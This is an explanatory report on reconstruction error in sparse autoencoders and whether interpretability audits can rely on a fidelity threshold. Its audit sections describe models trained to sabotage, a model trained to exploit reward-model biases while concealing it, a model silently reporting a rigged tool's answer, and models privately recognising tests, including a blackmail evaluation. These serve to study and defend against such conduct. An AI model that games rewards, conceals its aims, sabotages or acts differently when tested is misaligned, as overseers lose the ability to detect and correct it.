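# Reconstruction error and interpretability in sparse autoencoders, and whether audits can set a fidelity threshold

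## How a sparse autoencoder works and why its error matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector of those numbers as a short list of active units, which researchers hope is easier to read than the vector. SAEs have spread quickly since 2023 through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies from language processing alone.

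The vector that an SAE rebuilds from its list of features is close to the original but not equal to it. A researcher browsing for ideas can usually accept this error. It is a bigger problem for an auditor, who has to tell a regulator or a customer what a model does or does not represent, because the missing part might contain what the audit is about. One possible remedy is a fidelity threshold, a minimum reconstruction score that an SAE must reach before its evidence counts. Whether one threshold could work for many different models depends on what the error consists of, and therefore on how an SAE produces it.

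### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the standard design for language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors of numbers for each token. The vector at one point inside the network is called an activation. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus every layer output so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

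Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates in the residual stream to have their own meanings, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

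The usual explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a concept or direction that the model itself uses, such as "this text is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which they call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

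Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example of storing two yes-or-no features in one number by subtracting the second from the first. A positive result means the first feature is present, and a negative result means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each occurs independently on 1% of inputs. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. The scheme therefore needs sparsity and a nonlinear step, and an SAE has both.

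Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, and it has critics. The toy networks ran on synthetic data, and Elhage and Hume's group wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, a 45° rotation makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions don't overlap.

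### From activation to latents and back

If many sparse features share a few dimensions, recovering them means finding a large set of directions such that a handful of them suffices for any one activation. An SAE learns those directions together with a rule for choosing among them. For an activation x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting vector z has one entry for each latent, or unit of the SAE's dictionary. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions weighted by z, plus an offset c. The number of latents is the dictionary width, which is normally much larger than the dimension of x. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer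 of 512 neurons. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral, because an investigator still has to show whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large sample of activations (8 billion in that early work) so as to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows with the activity in z, and λ sets its weight. Some designs add a term to help training, and others drop the penalty and enforce sparsity inside σ. This loss does not measure whether a person can understand a latent or whether the model uses it.

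This example uses an activation of three numbers, x = (4, 1, 2), and a dictionary of five latents with invented meanings. To keep the arithmetic short, both offsets are zero and each row of the encoder equals the direction of its latent. The encoder's output for each latent is therefore the dot product of x with that latent's direction. The calculation goes through encoding, sparsification and reconstruction, following the order in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026).

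| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | Two largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Legal language | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Looks like a safety test | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.6 | 0 |
| Poetry | (0, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |

Decoding gives 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.32, 1.76). Subtracting that from x leaves an error of (0, −0.32, 0.24), with a squared length of 0.16. The squared length of x is 21, so the SAE has missed less than 1% of it. Keeping only the French latent gives a reconstruction of (4, 0, 0) and raises the squared error to 5, or 24% of 21. Keeping all three positive latents makes the reconstruction exact.

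The L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser and more readable description. For a given training method and a fixed width, though, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that making the description sparser typically reduces fidelity. As L0 approaches the dimension of the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial and the reader is back with a dense vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places the best interpretability at intermediate settings of λ. In practice, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the typical range of L0, and a suite of SAEs from June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), uses 80 and 160. The choice within that range matters because a wrong L0 can yield wrong latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues.

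An SAE's stated width can overstate how many working latents it has, because some latents stop responding to any input during training. Researchers call these latents dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Up to 90% of their latents died when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the leftover error. Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive. Even the number of live latents doesn't show how many features the model has, because many latents may overlap.

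### How different designs limit the active latents

The early language-model SAEs used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. The penalty switches off weak latents, but it also makes the strong ones weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. In the example above, with λ = 1, the loss is lowest when French is at 3.5, legal language is at 1.7 and the test latent is off. The same two latents are active as before, but the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.66. Much of the later design work aims to remove shrinkage.

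*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into two paths. One determines which latents are active, and the other estimates their strengths. The penalty applies to the first path. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. The JumpReLU design in *Jumping Ahead* learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the test latent and keep 4 and 2.2 at full strength. JumpReLU training also penalises the number of active latents directly.

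TopK, the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest latents on every token, as the table does with k = 2. TopK needs no penalty because the designer sets L0 directly. But some tokens contain more to describe than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead fix the average number of latents per token across a batch, and they found that some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latents do not depend on the other texts in the batch.

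Matryoshka SAEs address a different fault, which is that training for sparsity favors replacing a general latent with narrower ones or leaving gaps in what it responds to. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for female-coded words that stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was wide enough to hold a separate latent for that name. Researchers call this absorption. The Matryoshka design, which can use BatchTopK to set the number of active latents, trains nested dictionaries. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger block that includes the first must do the same, and so on, which keeps the early latents general. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the design cut an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but lowered explained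 variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, by two percentage points. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees the same valuable latents will reappear from one training run to the next.

### What the error hides from an auditor

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model treats its input as a safety test. On the token in the table, the active latents are labeled "French text" and "legal language". The SAE leaves out a component of size 0.4, which lies entirely along the direction for tests. By squared error, the SAE is more than 99% accurate on this token, but if a later layer multiplies the test direction by ten, that layer gets 4 from the original activation and nothing from the reconstruction.

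Although the numbers are contrived, the mechanism is real. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can be very different from how much the direction affects the output. Shi and colleagues report an example from Braun and colleagues (2024). An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE that Braun's group trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations used two. When the group replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at positions after the first token, the model's output barely changed. An SAE can evidently use many latents on a direction that hardly affects the output, and the same loss function would let it neglect a low-variance direction that matters more.

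An inactive latent is thus weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Reconstruction error is one reason, but Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same conclusion from absorption and from splitting, where several narrow latents each cover part of a concept. In both cases the reconstruction contains the information, but through latents with different labels, so lowering the error would not restore it to the latent the auditor is watching.

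Reconstruction error also affects experiments that edit a latent. Suppose the auditor switches off the legal latent to see whether the model's answer changes. Feeding the edited reconstruction, (4, 0, 0), back into the model removes both the legal component and the 0.4 of test direction, so if the answer changes, the auditor can't tell which removal caused it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe adding the unreconstructed part back as a remedy, which here gives (4, −0.32, 0.24). The edit then changes only the legal component, although the model may never produce the resulting vector on its own.

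The auditor can add the error back because subtracting x̂ from x gives the error for any token. Other tools can analyze it, but it lacks the labels that the auditor wanted from an SAE.

### Accurate, readable, used

A "good" SAE can mean one that reconstructs accurately, one whose latents people can understand, or one whose latents are the features the model uses. A fidelity threshold tests only accuracy, and an accurate SAE often doesn't have the other two properties.

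Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation and exactly one active at a time. It has perfect reconstruction and the lowest possible L0, but it explains nothing because it is a lookup table. Real dictionaries are less extreme, but good sparsity and fidelity don't guarantee interpretability there either. The Gated SAE team had raters score 342 latents from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), in most cases without knowing which design each came from. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher, a difference too small to rule out a tie. So a design that roughly halved the number of active latents at comparable fidelity brought no clear gain in interpretability. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, had cleaner latents but slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient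 for judging an SAE, which seems right.

Accurate reconstruction does not show which features the model uses either. If we replace the legal and test directions in the example with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), at strengths 1 and 2, the SAE still rebuilds x exactly when all three latents are active, but from a different set of directions. Sparsity across many activations is supposed to favour the right set, and under suitable conditions it does, but we cannot distinguish the two dictionaries by reconstruction error alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) states that if the latents' values are wrong, the attribution to features is wrong, however faithful the reconstruction is.

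Because an SAE learns from activations alone, a readable latent might also describe a pattern in the training data that the network never acts on. Bricken and colleagues tested for this with a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses, though the model had only one layer and the researchers say they picked the latents they studied because they were easy to analyse.

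Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about how a model works, because it may change the model's answer through a route the model was not using before. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), who studied an editing direction with two components. One component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could drive the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carried the signal from the first component to the second and changed the model's answer.

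## How much error different audit findings can tolerate

An auditor could use an SAE to support four kinds of finding: that a concept is present in an activation, that a latent causes some behaviour, that a list of latents explains the behaviour, or that a dangerous concept is absent. Reconstruction error barely weakens a finding of presence but can invalidate a finding of absence, so an auditor has to know which kind of finding the SAE is meant to support before judging whether it is accurate enough.

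### Four kinds of finding

To show that a concept is present, an auditor needs a latent that is active when the concept is there and inactive otherwise. The encoder computes the latent's strength from the original activation, before any reconstruction, so a latent can be a good detector even in an SAE that reconstructs the rest of the activation badly. By Bricken and colleagues' figures, for example, their Arabic latent was about 3,300 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other, and calculating that ratio doesn't involve the reconstruction error.

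The unreconstructed part can still change what the finding means. Suppose a latent for deception is active because the model is reading a crime novel, but the SAE doesn't capture that the text is fiction. The activation represents deception, but the model isn't planning to deceive anyone. The auditor therefore needs confirmation that doesn't depend on the same SAE, such as the text itself, the model's training data or a classifier trained on the original activations. With that confirmation, it hardly matters whether the SAE missed 5% of the activation or 40%.

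A causal finding also tolerates a lot of error, provided the auditor adds the unreconstructed part back after editing the latent. This is true only of positive results. If the model represents a legal concept at strength 3 and the latent captures 2 of it, switching off the latent leaves 1 in place. That may be enough to produce the same answer, and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the concept.

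Error counts directly against a claim that a list of latents explains a behaviour, because the unreconstructed part is a rival explanation. Suppose a later layer bases its decision on the dot product of the activation x with some vector r. Writing e for the unreconstructed part and dᵢ for the direction of latent i:

r·x = Σ zᵢ(r·dᵢ) + r·c + r·e

The sum is the latents' contribution, r·c comes from the decoder's offset, and r·e is what the list leaves out. In the earlier worked example, x was (4, 1, 2) and e was (0, −0.32, 0.24), whose squared length is less than 1% of x's. If r is (1, 0, 0), the result is 4, all from the latents. If r is (0, −8, 6), the result is also 4, but all from e. If r is (1, −8, 6), the result is 8, half from the French latent and half from e. So the same SAE, on the same token, can explain all, half or none of a behaviour. Real layers are nonlinear, so these shares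 are approximate, but an auditor would still do better to report the share for the behaviour in question than the SAE's overall score.

For an absence finding, the auditor has to argue that the tool would have detected the concept if it had been there. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has the concept, and s the probability that the tool detects it if so. If the tool never raises a false alarm, then:

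P(present, given that the tool found nothing) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 10%, a tool with an s of 90% lowers the probability to about 1%. If the SAE reconstructs none of the concept, s is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

A high reconstruction score does not guarantee a high s. If a concept is on at strength a for a share q of tokens and off for the rest, it adds a²q(1 − q) to the variance of the activations. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 therefore accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance, even if it is so strong that a² equals the total variance. An SAE could miss it completely and still have an explained variance of 99.99%. Many dangerous concepts are presumably rare in ordinary text, so this is the case auditors should worry about.

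The auditor can estimate s by running the audit on models that are known to have the problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. A human working with an automated agent caught all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign models. Three successes out of three are encouraging but compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%. At that rate, a clean result would lower a 10% probability only to 6.6%. The team also did not train the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the detection rate could be lower for models that do.

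### An audit with a known answer

A harder test uses a model that does hide its aims. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective for auditors to try to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. This model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

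An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom, but to solve the game they must find the root cause, which is that the model is exploiting what it has learned about the errors of reward models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a language-model agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the root cause in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

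Those figures cover all the tools together. For SAEs in particular, the results depended on the SAE's training data. According to Fraser-Taliente's paper, earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful SAE may therefore have been mostly a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents.

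When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic data, the SAE did not reliably improve the agent's chances in any configuration. It had latents for individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept of reward-model bias. The chocolate latent supported a correct finding that the preference was present. But an auditor who used the same SAE to certify that the model had no concept of reward-model bias would have been wrong. A higher reconstruction score on generic text probably wouldn't have prevented this error, because a concept that hardly occurs in generic text contributes almost nothing to the score.

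*AuditBench* (2026) would allow the same kind of comparison on more cases. It gives an investigator agent one extra tool at a time, including SAEs, and has the agent audit models with implanted hidden behaviours. This measures what each tool adds to an audit, which a reconstruction score can't do.

### Rebuilding activations through text

Fraser-Taliente's group also gave the agent a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the list of latents with a few short paragraphs. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's input vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between that vector and the original activation, much as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by regression, and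 the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while explained variance went up. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then added a penalty during reinforcement learning. The initial training typically gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs in the paper went on to reach 0.6 to 0.8.

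As reconstruction improved during training, the NLAs' text became more informative. The group ran five tests in which it could predict what an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Scores rose during training for all three models, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had lower explained variance than the two smaller models' NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a threshold on explained variance could have rejected the most informative of the three NLAs.

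Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful either. They contained many false statements about the input, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

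Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, mainly to generate hypotheses. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, even before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and it later found such examples in the data. An NLA that leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained was good enough here because the team could check the hypothesis against the training data.

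In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The team tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, which estimates the effect of SAE latents on a particular output. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" had a larger estimated effect than one for "ends in 92".

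The group's causal experiments with NLAs fit the argument about adding the error back. Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the NLA text to mouse references, passed both texts through the reconstructor, and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the original activation. Errors shared by both vectors cancel out, and the rest of the activation stays in place. This redirected the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The lost part of the activation may explain this, or the NLA may have been reading the wrong layer. In Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

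NLAs also detected signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without writing so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. They took the 4% rate on transcripts from ordinary coding work as the noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. An auditor who relied on the NLA alone would have missed test awareness that the model had stated in some transcripts.

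On the hidden-objective model, agents with an NLA found the root cause even without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its explanations might have come from what it had learned about the Oxford paper rather than from the activation. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models, which counts somewhat against this possibility. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from model internals, although SAE evidence was eligible too. When agents could search the documents from the first training stage, the search was enough to find the root cause, and the NLA added nothing.

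### Auditing without a reconstruction step

An auditor could avoid reconstruction error, without training a second network, by studying the model's own neurons. Transformer layers contain blocks of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. These contributions add up exactly to the block's output.

Researchers had turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written under Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", but its automated description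 does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons were mostly better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but tended to do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before finetuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, though an outside auditor may not have that earlier model.

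Unlearning methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, and they do lower a model's test scores. But most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap examined, which targeted knowledge about cyberattacks, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A failed test is therefore also weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, even though testing involves no reconstruction.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes the case for neurons further. Cammarata helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but now argues that the early evidence for it was misread. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99%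 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that spread from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If this is right, auditors have been accepting reconstruction error unnecessarily, because they have been using SAEs to separate things that were already separate. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that each direction of a neuron's output, positive or negative, has one main job in roughly 90% of cases and two related jobs in another 7%, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary and, Cammarata says, depend on what counts as a single job and how weak a response is included. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds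 that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

Using neurons can also leave a remainder, because a list of every neuron is too long to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This makes the list much shorter, but a rare dangerous concept could be among the discarded responses, just as it could be in the part a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The labels are also imperfect. From a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy comparison. When descriptions were used to simulate a neuron's strength token by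 token, the simulations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

An auditor who uses neurons instead of an SAE to support an absence finding no longer has to ask what the SAE lost, but has to show that the neuron descriptions cover everything the neurons do, including concepts spread over many of them. Neurons have a clearer advantage for findings of presence and cause, where the auditor can work on the model's own parts.

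### Searching for unknown concepts

The largest interpretability teams have become less interested in taking whole models apart. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team previously aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

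The new priorities include investigating known incidents and monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express. Incident investigators already know that something happened and want to find the cause, so a fairly inaccurate tool may be enough. Monitoring requires more accuracy because when a monitor reports nothing, people will tend to conclude that nothing is wrong, which is effectively an absence finding.

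A reasonable defence of SAEs here is that an auditor can't train a classifier for a concept nobody has thought of. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, made this case in 2025 even as they scaled back their SAE research, partly because SAEs seemed to discard information about harmful intent. While building a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, they used SAEs and found that the two groups differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to stay useful for such exploratory debugging, but concede that simpler methods could plausibly have found the formatting problem too.

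SAEs now compete with neurons and NLAs as exploratory tools, since none of them need the auditor to name a concept in advance. SAEs have less capacity than NLAs to invent things, because their encoders are simple functions of the activation, and they take less compute to run. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor could run an SAE over the whole transcript, then use an NLA, a classifier or a causal experiment on the passages where something unexpected turns up. If the SAE misses a concept at this stage, the auditor loses a lead but has not yet claimed that the model is safe.

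## Measuring reconstruction error

An evaluator can compare an SAE's reconstruction x̂ directly with the activation x, or can replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much the model's predictions change. Researchers have several scores for each approach, and they often use the same name for different formulas. A claim that an SAE is "95% faithful" means little to an auditor who doesn't know which formula the evaluator used and what they compared the SAE with.

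### Scores that compare activations

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in length and the SAE makes the same relative mistakes, the squared error quadruples. Evaluators therefore usually divide it by the error of a very crude guess, which is to answer with the mean activation μ every time. For N tokens:

FVU = Σₙ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ‖xₙ − μ‖²

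explained variance = 1 − FVU

Gao and colleagues call this kind of ratio, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a normalised squared error. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always guessing the mean gives 1. A bad enough SAE can have an FVU above 1, which makes its explained variance negative (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026).

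Explained variance depends on how spread out the activations are as well as on the SAE. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares SAEs with eight active latents at the middle layers of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Explained variance was 81% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. It was higher for the larger model, despite almost four times the squared error per token, because the variance of the activations was 18 times as large. As a share of each activation's length, the error averaged 51% in the smaller model and 58% in the larger.

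A few tokens with very large activations could produce this pattern, because they dominate both sums in the FVU. Gao and colleagues found that at most layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the first token of a text had an activation more than ten times as long as the others. Their SAEs reconstructed first tokens very well by normalised squared error, yet replacing activations with reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more at that position than elsewhere. They scaled every activation to the same length before measuring errors, which stops long activations from dominating the score.

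Without that step, the length of the test texts can greatly change the result. Suppose the first token of each text is at a squared distance of 400 from the mean and every other token is at a squared distance of 1. Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs first tokens perfectly but captures half the variance of the rest. Explained variance is then 88% with texts of 128 tokens, 64% with texts of 1,024 tokens, and 50% if the evaluator leaves out first tokens.

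Cosine similarity avoids this problem by giving every token equal weight. It measures whether x and x̂ point the same way:

cosine similarity = (1/N) Σₙ (xₙ · x̂ₙ) / (‖xₙ‖ ‖x̂ₙ‖)

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), among others, uses this definition. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the reconstruction, so it can't detect shrinkage. An SAE that returned every activation at half its length would have a cosine similarity of 1, although its squared error would be a quarter of the activation's squared length. Cosine similarity can also be high because all the activations share a large component. If the activations for two tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the SAE returns (10, 0) for both, cosine similarity is 0.995, but explained variance is zero because the reconstructions capture none of the difference between the tokens.

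### Different formulas for explained variance

The FVU formula above divides one sum by another. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, warned other researchers that SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, instead calculated a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios:

per-token FVU = (1/N) Σₙ (‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖²)

If two tokens' squared distances from the mean are 1 and 9, and their squared errors are 0.5 and 0.9, dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1.4/10, so explained variance is 86%. Averaging the per-token ratios, 0.5 and 0.1, gives an FVU of 0.3, so explained variance is 70%. The per-token version gives more weight to tokens near the mean, and a token almost exactly on the mean can make the score meaningless.

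Heimersheim had mixed scores from both formulas in one comparison, which made a simple clustering method look too good relative to SAEs. Another researcher, Josh Engels, pointed out the difference. The two versions were roughly proportional for SAEs at the same layer, but their ratio varied between layers. Researchers can therefore use either version consistently to rank SAEs for one layer, but auditors can't use either for a fixed cut-off, because the cut-off would mean something different at each layer.

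SAEBench now reports a corrected explained variance score beside the old one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used SAEBench to evaluate SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For an SAE on the residual stream, explained variance was 86.7% by the current formula and 73.4% by the old one, which is presumably the per-token version. An auditor with an 80% threshold would accept or reject the same SAE depending on the software version. For an SAE on the output of the layer's attention block, the scores were 80.2% and 70.8%, a smaller gap, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not convert one score into the other.

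Some papers use the variance of the error in place of its average square. In this version, which appears in both *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), j runs over the dimensions of the activation:

explained variance = 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

Variance doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount, so an SAE could add the same wrong vector to every reconstruction without lowering this score. On text like the training data, this error is usually small because training can remove any constant error by adjusting the decoder's offset c. On the unusual text that an auditor may care about, such as transcripts of an agent at work, the average error could be larger, and the score would not show it.

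The tokens used to calculate the mean and variance also affect the result. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calculates each variance over the tokens in one evaluation batch. If a batch contains only French legal texts, its activations vary less than those of a mixed batch, so the same squared error is a larger share of the variance.

The best default for an audit is probably to divide the total squared error by the total squared deviation from the mean, as *Aligned Training* (2026) does, with one mean for the whole evaluation set. This counts constant errors and prevents tokens near the mean from inflating the result, but it still needs a rule for tokens with very large activations.

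### Scores that compare the model's loss

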